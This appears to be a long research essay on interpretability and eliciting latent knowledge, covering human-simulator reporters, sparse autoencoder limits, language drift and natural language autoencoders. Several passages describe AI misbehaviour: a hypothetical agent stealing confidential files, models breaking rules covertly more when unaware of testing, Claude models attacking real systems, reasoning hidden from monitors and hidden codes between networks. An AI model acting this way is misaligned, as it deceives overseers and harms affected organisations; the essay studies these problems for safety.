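Earlier, $K(c \mid B)$ was the length of the shortest description of a concept $c$ for a listener with background knowledge $B$. Here the listener is a machine, and the concepts are ours. Let $B_M$ be the predictor's model, $c_1, \dots, c_n$ the human concepts that the questions involve, and $S$ the length of the human simulator. Ignoring any parts that the definitions share, the penalty selects the translator only if

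$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(c_i \mid B_M) < S$$

Suppose the simulator takes $S$ = 10 million bits and the questions involve 1,000 concepts. If the predictor already has something close to each concept, a definition might take 2,000 bits. The translator then needs 2 million bits, so the penalty favours it. If the predictor's ontology is so different that each definition takes 50,000 bits, the translator needs 50 million bits, while $S$ stays the same because it depends on people, not on the predictor. The penalty then favours the simulator, which is the wrong reporter, and does so more strongly as the predictor's ontology gets further from ours.

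Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by three fixed rules. Some patterns of cells travel across the grid like objects. Suppose people can see only how many cells are on in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They might still learn that a certain kind of object moves diagonally at a steady speed. The predictor tracks only cells, so a translator needs the exact pattern for each kind of object. A pattern that fills one block can take up to a million bits to specify. As the patterns grow, the rules for how the objects behave get longer much more slowly than the patterns do, so for large enough patterns, simulating the person takes fewer bits than translating.

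A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to infer what happened from the video. The penalty helps only if the training cases are hard enough that this inference takes a lot of computing time.

Another idea is to penalize reporters that depend on the last steps of the predictor's computation, where the finished video appears. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera permanently shows a fake image, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter penalized for using later steps could stop at this point and answer "safe".

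"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a counterexample to each proposal it analyses in detail. Its standard is deliberately strict, and a method fails if anyone can describe a plausible predictor that defeats it. So the counterexamples don't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

### Imitative generalization

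A different approach is to find an explanation that people can use themselves. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains a simplified version of one of Christiano's ideas with dog photographs. Every husky in the labelled photographs $D$ happens to be standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. An ordinary classifier may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky", and would then fail to recognise the huskies on grass.

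The method searches instead for a set of instructions $z$, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", and chooses

$$z^* = \arg\max_z\; P_H(z)\, P_H(D \mid z)$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the instructions before seeing the data, and $P_H(D \mid z)$ is the probability people would assign to the correct labels if they accepted the instructions. Both the wolf rule and the snow rule fit the labelled photographs, but people find the wolf rule more plausible, so it scores higher. People then use $z^*$ to label a sample of the new photographs, and a network learns from those labels. Because the network is trained to imitate people on the kind of picture it will be used on, it doesn't have to extend a rule to a new kind.

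The method can accept a true explanation that people find implausible, if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose people give a false explanation a probability of one in a hundred and the true one a probability of one in a trillion. The true one starts behind by a factor of $10^{10}$, or about 33 bits. If it makes each correct label twice as probable as the false one does, it gains one bit per example and is ahead after 34 examples. If it gains only 0.01 bits per example, it needs more than 3,300. If both explanations fit the labelled data equally well and differ only on cases nobody can check, more data of the same kind won't help, and the method will still favour the false one because people find it more plausible.

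An explanation that relies on an alien concept can score poorly on the likelihood as well as on the prior, even if it is true. The likelihood, $P_H(D \mid z)$, depends on how well people predict with $z$, not on how well a machine would, and people will predict poorly if they can't apply the concept. The method therefore looks for the best explanation that people can use, which may not be the one that a freely trained network would use.

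Barnes suggests letting $z$ be a neural network with written notes, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then run parts of the network that they don't fully understand. Someone could mislabel the snow detector as a husky detector and still fit the training data, so people have to check whether the notes match the network's structure. They would rightly be suspicious of a husky detector that responded to snow but not to fur or ears. But this check relies on their sense of what a concept should depend on, and an accurate note about an unfamiliar concept could look just as suspicious.

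Christiano and colleagues also object that, even if the search works perfectly, the best model of the vault may have no variable for diamonds. People would then have a model that predicted the video very well but would still need a translator to find out whether the diamond was there.

### Two ways to miss a concept

Researchers can fail to find a human concept in a machine, as when a predictor represents the diamond only through billions of points in space. They can also fail to notice a machine concept that people lack. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. A perfect direct translator would answer every question about diamonds and thieves, but nobody would ask it about a distinction they had never drawn. Learning an unfamiliar chess concept from AlphaZero doesn't show grandmasters where it represents a familiar one.

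Christiano and colleagues aim only at the first problem, which they call narrow elicitation and which doesn't include explaining new concepts. In one of their examples, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the machine's model contains viruses. If ten people catch flu at a party and the people ask whether miasma was responsible, the reporter should answer yes, because viruses produce the pattern they call miasma. If someone poisoned the guests instead, it should answer no. The people would get useful answers without hearing about viruses.

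They argue that this may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people alive, healthy and free to learn, people can work out the harder questions later. They also want a reporter to reveal when something looks normal for an abnormal reason, though it wouldn't have to explain the reason. (Anomaly detection pursues a similar aim without a translation.)

The argument is reasonable when people can eventually recognize the harm. The first users of X-rays had no concept of a radiation dose, but they could have asked a reporter whether anyone's skin would burn within a month. If they had asked only whether anything harmful had touched the skin, a truthful answer in their own terms might have been no. Narrow elicitation therefore depends on people asking about outcomes, and on those outcomes appearing soon enough to ask about.

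The two problems can also interact over time, so even someone who cares only about familiar concepts has a reason to watch for new ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility of a system suddenly developing new concepts that break a translator that had worked until then. It distinguishes learning that a particular dog exists from concluding that there are no such things as dogs. If a system came to the second kind of conclusion about human beings, safety rules about them might no longer refer to anything in its model.

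### If translation fails altogether

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to whether powerful AI systems will share human concepts. Wentworth expects that they mostly will, but sees perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right and they won't.

Wentworth first considers an extreme case, in which a faithful translation of human concepts is too long to fit in the system. Nobody could then give the system human values or reliable instructions, because human concepts would have no accurate counterpart inside it. Nobody could make it corrigible, or disposed to accept correction from people, unless corrigibility turned out to be an unusually natural concept. A system that valued "humans" would value its own version of the concept, and might replace us with something that fitted that version and took fewer resources.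 Interpretability would provide weak correlations that failed in new situations. If all this were true, Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable.

In the more realistic version, a translation exists but is very long, so training would have to be extremely precise to instil it. The length of the translation, $K(c \mid B_M)$, also determines whether a penalty on complexity selects the direct translator.

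Yudkowsky's reply is less extreme than the position Wentworth describes. Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects more divergence in concepts tied to actions, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. For instance, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand" but several categories for how well different methods work on a problem. He considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective. He also suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether training can reliably point an AI at a chosen goal, even when a short translation exists. Wentworth answered that they probably agree about this, since he doesn't expect training to do so either.

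Other commenters doubted that reflective concepts are so hard to share. One argued that a system that predicts people well will need to represent their values, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. Another pointed out that we could learn what an alien species finds easy to understand without finding the same things easy ourselves. These replies are reasons to think that human values are somewhere in the machine's model, but not that the machine will act on them.

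They also complicate the vault example. A predictor that represents people's beliefs accurately already contains much of what a human simulator needs. As Christiano and colleagues note, a reporter could reuse that part of the predictor instead of learning to simulate people from scratch. A machine that understands human concepts well might therefore make both the right reporter and the wrong one easier to learn.

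### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem on natural latents guarantees that a translation exists when the theorem's conditions hold. But it doesn't limit the translation's length, so we can't infer from it whether a penalty on complexity would select the direct translator.

Language models that describe another model's activations are closer to being reporters. However, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that they often rely on their own knowledge of the world instead of the activations. When they do, they resemble the human simulator, which gives a plausible answer without using what the predictor has worked out. The self-explanations in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) are more encouraging, because at least some of what those models reported seems to come from their own workings.

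Ma and colleagues' 2026 tests of supposed reasoning features show how to expose a false match between a human concept and something in a model. But they were possible only because people can tell whether a passage contains reasoning. In the vault example, people can't detect the thefts that would distinguish the two reporters.

For such cases, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that simulates people should not report tampering when everything looks fine, so even one such report deserves attention. The method still needs at least one reporter that has learned to do something other than predict what people would believe.

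## Where unfamiliar concepts drop out of a study, and whether safety suffers

Suppose a model that does office work uses a concept for anything that somebody checked, that has changed since, and that nobody will check again before relying on it. Examples are a bridge that an engineer inspected the week before a flood, a file that a colleague approved before its last edit, and a door pass that still works after its holder has left the company. Programmers have a term for when this happens in software, but most people have no word for the general case. Call the concept $q$, and suppose that one direction in the model's activations tracks it.

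The example is imaginary, and $q$ is only mildly unfamiliar, since anyone can learn it from two sentences. (Nobody could write down a concept that people can't learn.) Even so, a typical study could lose $q$ at almost every stage.

### Choosing targets and data

Pierucci and colleagues point out that most interpretability research begins with a property people have already named, such as sentiment, truth, refusal or political perspective. A probe trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones would reveal nothing about $q$ unless the honest and dishonest statements happened to differ in it, and then the researchers would probably mistake $q$ for deception. There are good reasons to work this way. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a team that now chooses tasks that bear on important safety problems and can be tested on today's models. Such tasks make it much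 easier to tell whether a method works, but people have to recognize a problem before they can design a task around it.

A team can train an SAE without choosing target concepts, but the SAE may not learn a feature for a concept that is rare in the text. Templeton and colleagues looked for features for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Their dictionaries usually had a feature for a concept only if its frequency was above a threshold of roughly one divided by the number of working features. In their largest dictionary, about 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working features. A concept therefore had an even chance of getting its own feature if it occurred about once in 12 million tokens, or slightly less often.

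If $q$ occurs once in a billion tokens of web text, finding it would take a dictionary with about a billion working features, even if $q$ came up every day in the model's office work. But the rule was tested only on concepts with an unambiguous one-word name, so it may not hold for something like $q$.

The team could instead apply its SAE to transcripts of office work, where $q$ is common. But an SAE may fit text unlike its training data badly. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derived conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must meet. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data, but increasingly failed to meet them as the test data became less like it.

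### What an autoencoder's design assumes

Each type of SAE suits concepts arranged in a certain way in activation space. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the assumptions built into three common designs. Each feature switches on at a flat boundary in a ReLU SAE, the standard kind, and in a JumpReLU SAE, a variant in which a feature must exceed a threshold to count as active.

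To see the problem, suppose three equally common concepts sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Any feature that is active at 1 must also be active at 0 or 2, so at least half of the cases it picks out are wrong. Hindupur and colleagues measure this with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of a feature's active cases that belong to the concept, and $R$ is the share of the concept's cases on which the feature is active. For the middle concept, $P$ is at most 0.5, so even with $R = 1$ the score can't exceed 0.67.

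A TopK SAE activates at most $k$ features for every input, which is too few for a concept that varies in more than $k$ independent ways.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions in four experiments. The first used artificial clusters of points in two dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored a perfect 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but never more than 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. The second used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. These clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than that cluster's number of directions.

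The other two experiments used real networks. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, the features of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs matched parts of speech imperfectly, and the best level of sparsity depended on the part of speech. In the vision model DINOv2, the SAEs' features matched some of the ten classes of photographs better than others.

The researchers also built an SAE without these two assumptions, called SpaDE. It computes the activity of its features as

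$$z = \mathrm{sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d(a, W))$$

where $d(a, W)$ lists the squared distances from the activation $a$ to a set of learned reference points, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. Sparsemax turns the list into numbers that add up to 1 and sets most of them to zero, so a feature is active only near its own reference point. SpaDE's best features scored a perfect 1 on both kinds of cluster, on the parts of speech and on four of the ten classes of photograph.

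SpaDE also makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues don't recommend it for every purpose. They tested only concepts that exclude one another, such as photographs of fish and photographs of churches, whereas $q$ can apply to bridges, files or door passes, so it's unclear which design would suit it best. Their general conclusion still seems right. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025) adds that researchers usually compare SAEs by sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, which aren't enough to reveal which concepts an SAE can find.

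### Features that split, merge or scatter

An SAE may also represent $q$ in pieces. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. A large dictionary might similarly split $q$ into separate features for bridge inspections, code reviews and door passes, all of which would look like ordinary topics.

An SAE that favours sparsity can also merge features, as it could with "French" and "law". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the similar example of "red" and "triangle" becoming "red triangle". A related rule among Dorrell's conditions is that an optimal feature never turns on only while another is active. So if every case of $q$ in the training data involves an inspection, an optimal SAE can't have one feature for inspections and another for $q$. It could instead have one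 for inspections where $q$ holds and another for all other inspections, and a person reading the examples would probably label both "inspections".

(Dorrell also attributes pairs of frequently active features with opposite directions to the way SAEs are trained. This might explain why the casino-and-healthcare pattern in Gemma comes as a pair, but not what it represents.)

The concept $q$ could be a matter of degree, since a check may be slightly or badly out of date. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B arranges such concepts as years, temperatures and colours along smooth curves and surfaces. They trained five kinds of SAE on the model, and none captured a whole curve with a small group of features. Each feature covered part of a curve, and the parts overlapped. Among the features for calendar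 years, some tracked the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade.

Someone who looks at a single such feature may find no meaning in it or, as Bhalla and colleagues warn, a false one. The same curve can also be divided in many ways, which may help explain why training the same SAE twice on the same model and data can produce different concepts, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports.

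Bhalla and colleagues had some success in reassembling curves that an SAE had split into separate features. Without using any labels, they grouped features by which ones tended to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered temperature, colour and political bias. It also revealed a structure they hadn't known about, which tracks a familiar idea, the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They regard the method as an unreliable workaround until someone designs an SAE that treats curves as single objects.

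### What autoencoders leave unexplained

An SAE's reconstruction $\hat{a}$ is never exact, and $q$ could be in the remainder, $a - \hat{a}$. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They first tested how well a linear function of $a$ could predict it. Suppose the activation is $(3, 1)$ and the SAE has a feature for the first number only. The remainder is $(0, 1)$, which is the activation with its first number set to zero. The same rule gives the remainder for any other activation, so a linear function predicts it perfectly. We would therefore expect a predictable remainder if the SAE lacked some features.

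About half of the remainder was predictable in this way, although the figure ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues think that the features an SAE hasn't learned yet are mostly in this half. When dictionaries grew but the number of active features was fixed, the other half stayed about the same size in the middle layers. New SAEs trained on this other half reconstructed it poorly and produced features that were harder to interpret. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions made its predictions worse, and each half of the remainder contributed to this roughly in proportion to its size.

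Larger SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary may not be enough to find what is missing. These results don't show that the remainder contains unfamiliar concepts, but one of the tests that distinguished the two halves was an auto-interpretability score, and an unfamiliar concept could also score poorly on it.

Most of these losses have nothing to do with familiarity. An SAE can miss a London borough as easily as $q$, but Templeton and colleagues could notice the missing boroughs because boroughs have names, which their check requires. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active features, had the model describe them, and asked a person whether any description specifically identified that concept. Once researchers know that a named concept is missing, they can also train a probe for it.

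A combination of features may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Some combination could also specify $q$, but only someone who already had the concept would know which features to combine.

### Labels, searches and scores

Suppose $q$ does get its own feature. A describer reads the strongest examples, which mention inspections, approvals and permits, and writes "official checks and approvals". That is the nearest common phrase, but it leaves out everything distinctive about $q$. Newer tools might do better. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text, which could describe somebody approving something before it changed, if the format left enough room.

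The safety team then searches millions of labels for words like "deception", "sabotage" and "theft". The search doesn't return the label "official checks and approvals", so nobody examines the feature it describes. If someone scores the label, it will probably do badly, because the feature is inactive on most official checks. The team may discard the feature as uninterpretable, although Heap and colleagues found that even features of randomized networks can score well.

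The evidence is much better for some stages than for others. Researchers have measured gaps in dictionaries, the effects of an SAE's design and the unexplained remainder, but only with concepts they could already name. The claim that label searches miss important features is supported only by reasoning.

### From missed concepts to danger

The argument that all this makes AI systems less safe has four premises:

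1. The standards researchers use favour familiar concepts.
2. Models use some unfamiliar ones.
3. Some of these affect dangerous behaviour.
4. Other safety checks would not catch the danger.

The first claim is true of at least the choice of targets, the labels and the searches. Evidence from chess programs and image classifiers gives some support to the second. The argument therefore depends mainly on the other two.

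Pierucci and colleagues defend the third premise with hypothetical examples rather than a documented case. They describe the problem as one of construct completeness. Safety evaluations test for properties that people have specified, such as deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, but a model's behaviour could depend on a property nobody knew to specify. Image classifiers are probably the closest real example, although misclassifying a photograph is very different from an AI agent stealing data. Patterns that people can't see lead these classifiers to wrong answers, and attackers can exploit those patterns.

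The premise is still more plausible than it may sound, because the unfamiliar concept only has to be part of the condition under which a model does something harmful. Suppose the office agent copies confidential files to an outside server, but only when someone approved its permissions before the files became confidential and nobody will review those permissions in time. Stealing files is a familiar concept, and the unfamiliar one, $q$, is the condition that triggers the theft.

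The obvious objection to the fourth premise is that people define harm in human terms, so it should be enough to watch for harms they recognize and their known signs. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies. A monitor that detects confidential files going to an outside server can block the transfer without identifying $q$.

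Ordinary testing could also reveal the problem. Suppose $q$ holds in one task in 1,000, and the agent steals files in half of those. A test of 10,000 tasks drawn at random from real work would produce about five thefts on average, with only about a 0.7% chance of none. Testers could therefore discover the thefts without knowing why the agent stole files.

However, testers often build a fresh environment for each run. If nothing has had time to go out of date, $q$ never holds, and the agent will steal nothing no matter how many runs they do. The testers can't correct for this unless they realize that the age of a check matters. So the objection works as long as the tests resemble real use in every way that affects the model's behavior, including ways that nobody has thought of.

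Something similar has happened with a concept that people do have, the difference between a test and real use. Schoen and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, tested models for covert actions such as deliberately breaking rules. The models could take fewer such actions when they reasoned explicitly that they were being tested, and more when the researchers removed that reasoning. A tester who had never considered this difference would have overestimated how safe the models were.

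Knowing the cause of a harm also matters after someone has detected it. In 2026, Anthropic investigated several cases in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error let them reach other organizations' real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. The attacks didn't reliably stop when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, so an honest mistake, though the natural explanation, may not fully explain them. Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone.

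The case shows that people can recognize a harm, explain it sensibly in familiar terms, and find that a remedy based on that explanation doesn't reliably work. Pierucci and colleagues, who describe the case, don't claim that an unfamiliar concept was responsible.

For now, the fourth premise looks weak for many kinds of harm. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents were much easier to notice because they left plenty of evidence in the systems' written reasoning and logs. This may not last, because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

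One of these properties is that models have had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The earlier models tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. According to the article, AISI still considers monitoring useful. But the more a model can work out without writing it down, the more monitors have to rely on its actions and its activations, and a missed concept would matter most when they read activations.

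### Whether models plan in human concepts

Another objection is that language models learn from human writing, so any dangerous plan they made would probably consist of human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues describe one version of this view, the persona selection model, according to which a language model first learns to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, people can understand the assistant's goals and beliefs in roughly the terms they use for one another.

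This is a good reason to expect many plans to be readable. It is weaker for models that developers have trained further by trial and error, the method behind most of the recent gains in reasoning. In this training, a model writes out some reasoning and an answer, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on whether people can follow the reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how this affects the reasoning that models write. They define a model's language drift as

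$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is a question, and $P_{\text{human}}$ and $\pi$ give the probabilities that people and the model produce each combination of reasoning and answer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the model gives very low probability to things people would write. They prove that drift has no upper limit when training rewards only correct answers, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does limit it. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

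The last theorem doesn't show that more capable models must become harder to read, because the result depends heavily on how drift is defined. A model that always reasons in clear English but almost never makes the mistakes people make can have arbitrarily large drift, because it assigns those mistakes almost no probability. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

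Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on school maths problems. Some copies learned by imitating worked solutions and others by trial and error. Sullivan and Koller then showed other language models the beginning of a copy's solution, without the question, and had them guess the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, solutions from the copies trained by trial and error were harder to follow. In one example, a model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

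Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that the task was new to Llama and Gemma but not to Qwen. Before training, Qwen gave a correct answer on about 61% of problems, counting cases where it then kept writing and spoiled the result, compared with about 8% for Llama. Qwen therefore mostly had to learn when to stop, while Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve the problems. If the explanation is right, drift is most likely on problems that no model can solve yet, which developers most want to train on. But the evidence comes from only three small models and one set of problems.

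Larger models show some of the same signs. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, which found that leading reasoning models sometimes write unreadable passages in otherwise sensible reasoning. When Jose removed these passages, the models did considerably worse, so the passages weren't just noise. In 2026, Panfilov and colleagues also found unreadable text in the reasoning of leading models. In 2025, the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero reported that it mixed English and Chinese, and that penalizing this made its reasoning easier to read but reduced its performance.

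Training models together might have a stronger effect. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents first communicated in ordinary language and then trained on a shared task. The agents still found each other's messages useful, but the messages moved away from human language. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that such training could also change the distinctions models make internally, because it rewards whatever helps the agents coordinate.

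A change in wording isn't necessarily a change in concepts, though. Sullivan and Koller reprint a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. The wording is odd, but the idea is familiar. An unreadable passage could likewise be shorthand for ordinary steps. To test this, researchers could translate such passages into plain English and have the model continue from the translation. If it did just as well, only its wording would have drifted. If it did worse however careful the translation was, the original may have contained a distinction the translator missed.

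A model may not reliably translate another model's concepts, even if the two had similar training. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, initially identical copies of Llama, and likewise of Gemma, had more trouble following one another's solutions when trained by trial and error on the same problems than when trained by imitation. Trial and error seems to have made the copies diverge.

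## Studying a concept before it has a name

A safety team that had never thought of $q$, the concept of a check that has gone out of date, could still learn a lot about it. Even if they knew it only as feature 48,213 in an SAE's dictionary, they could find the feature again, measure when it is active, raise or lower it, and record what the office agent does. Pierucci and colleagues call this designation and separate it from interpretation, which means saying in human concepts what the feature distinguishes. A dictionary number, a set of coordinates, or a procedure that isolates the feature is enough to designate it.

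### Leaving the meaning until last

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structure first and meaning last:

1. Look for structure inside the model that recurs across prompts and datasets, without specifying what it should mean.
2. Change it, and compare the results with those of matched controls, such as an equally strong push in a random direction.
3. Repeat the test on new data, with the procedure fixed in advance.
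4. Map how the structure relates to others, for example which features lie close to it and which changes to the input leave it unaffected.
5. Only then try to describe it in words.

For step 2, let $Z$ be the feature's activity and $Y$ something measurable that the model does. The feature matters to $Y$ if

$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z + \delta)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = z))$$

where $do$ means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. $Y$ can be a familiar behaviour such as refusal, but it doesn't have to be. In one of their examples, it is whether the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter *a*. Removing a feature takes more care than raising it, because an activity of zero may not mean that the concept is absent. The researchers have to choose a reference value and justify it.

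A Bayes factor can measure the strength of the evidence. Suppose the agent skips its usual request for approval in 10% of control runs, and the team's hypothesis is that raising feature 48,213 increases this to 30%. In 30 runs with the feature raised, the agent skips the request 9 times. The Bayes factor is then

$$\frac{0.3^9 \times 0.7^{21}}{0.1^9 \times 0.9^{21}} \approx 100$$

so the result is about 100 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as it is if the feature does nothing. (In practice each hypothesis would cover a range of rates, and the calculation would average over the range.)

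The strength of this evidence depends on how many features the team tried. If they ran the same test on a million features that did nothing, about 2,000 would do at least this well by luck. Repeating the test on new data would leave about four of them, which is why step 3 matters so much in a search that starts without a hypothesis.

### Concept, mixture or artifact

Pierucci and colleagues would treat a structure as a candidate for an unfamiliar concept if researchers can find it reliably, if changing it affects the model, and if attempts to describe it give weak or unstable results. A mixture of ordinary features could meet all three conditions, and so could the casino-and-healthcare pair in Gemma, which is most likely a register for the current topic. The programme has no explicit test to exclude such cases.

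Another test is whether the feature has the same effect in an area that played no part in its discovery. Suppose the team found feature 48,213 in text about bridges, computer files and door passes. It might combine three separate topics or track something they share. The team doesn't know what the shared property would be, so they can't write new examples of it. But they can give the agent 1,000 hospital tasks, note where the feature is active, and check whether the agent skips requests for approval more often in those tasks and stops doing so when they lower the feature. If the feature only combined the three topics, there would be no reason to expect this result. A register would probably fail the test too, because its effect depends on the passage's topic.

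Passing this test would be good evidence of a single concept, but failing it would be weaker evidence against one, since a concept can have different effects in different settings.

Checking for artifacts of the method is easier. Pierucci and colleagues want independent methods to recover related structure, because a quirk of one SAE should not appear in the results of other methods. They also cite Menon and colleagues, who found SAE features that correlate with recognizable properties of the input but hardly affect what the model computes. The team could also look for the feature in a randomized copy of the network and check that its naturally occurring values affect the agent.

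No test of this kind can show that a concept is unfamiliar, because the describer may have been too weak, as DAFI's gains from revising its method suggest. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a feature with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of candidates

Step 1 needs a list of candidates that nobody had to think of beforehand. An SAE can supply one, and Peng and colleagues recommend using SAEs this way. As evidence that SAEs do badly with known concepts, they cite the 113 detection tasks and an evaluation by Wu and colleagues with 500 concepts. In that evaluation, four simpler methods, including just asking a language model, detected concepts better than an SAE did, and prompting and further training were better for steering. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than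 the original activation, so a classifier that uses the reconstruction is at a disadvantage.

Their evidence for discovery comes mainly from two studies. Movva and colleagues studied what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe those features. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting did, and human raters found them more helpful. Lindsey and colleagues studied how a Claude model completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of that line, and interventions confirmed that the model had planned its rhyme before starting the next line.

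These are real discoveries, but the concepts are familiar ones that count as unknown only in Peng and colleagues' sense.

Peng and colleagues also rely on descriptions to catch mistakes. With the description "mentions a protest", a researcher can label headlines directly and check whether protests attract clicks, even if the feature missed half the protests. Nobody can do that for a feature without a description. However, Movva and colleagues' method needs words only in its last stage, so a researcher could stop earlier and test on new headlines whether those with feature 4,112 active get more clicks. The prediction might be useful, but if it failed, the researcher couldn't tell whether the concept no longer attracted clicks or the feature no longer tracked the concept.

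### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can help to estimate how much of an activation existing words can carry. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer receives one activation $h$ and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens. A reconstructor sees only the description and produces $\hat{h}$, its best guess at the activation. Training rewards both for making the guess accurate, and the score is the fraction of variance explained:

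$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and reconstructing the activation perfectly scores 1. The three NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Taken at face value, the descriptions leave out 20–40% of the variation in the activations. This probably overestimates how much words can't convey. The verbalizer may not mention something it could have described, the length limit may leave no room for it, or the reconstructor may misread the description. Scores also kept rising with more training, though more and more slowly.

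An average can hide the loss of a single concept, too. If feature 48,213 accounts for 0.5% of the variance, the descriptions could omit it completely and the score could still be 0.995. Researchers could get round this by calculating the score for one direction $v$ at a time:

$$R_v = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(v \cdot h - v \cdot \hat{h})^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(v \cdot h - v \cdot \bar{h})^2}$$

The descriptions from an NLA that scores 0.8 overall would mostly fail to convey a feature with $R_v = 0.1$. If that feature also strongly affected behaviour, it would be a good place to look for an unfamiliar concept.

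A high score is harder to interpret. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the model, so it has the model's background knowledge ($B_M$), not ours ($B_h$). The rebuilding error therefore measures how well a description works for a listener with $B_M$, whereas human description length depends on $B_h$. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the rebuilding kept improving, so the two networks had evidently developed a code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both networks on ordinary summaries written by another Claude model.

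They then checked the finished NLAs for hidden codes by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French. The score fell only slightly each time. This is good evidence that most of the information is in the text's ordinary meaning, not in some pattern of word choice.

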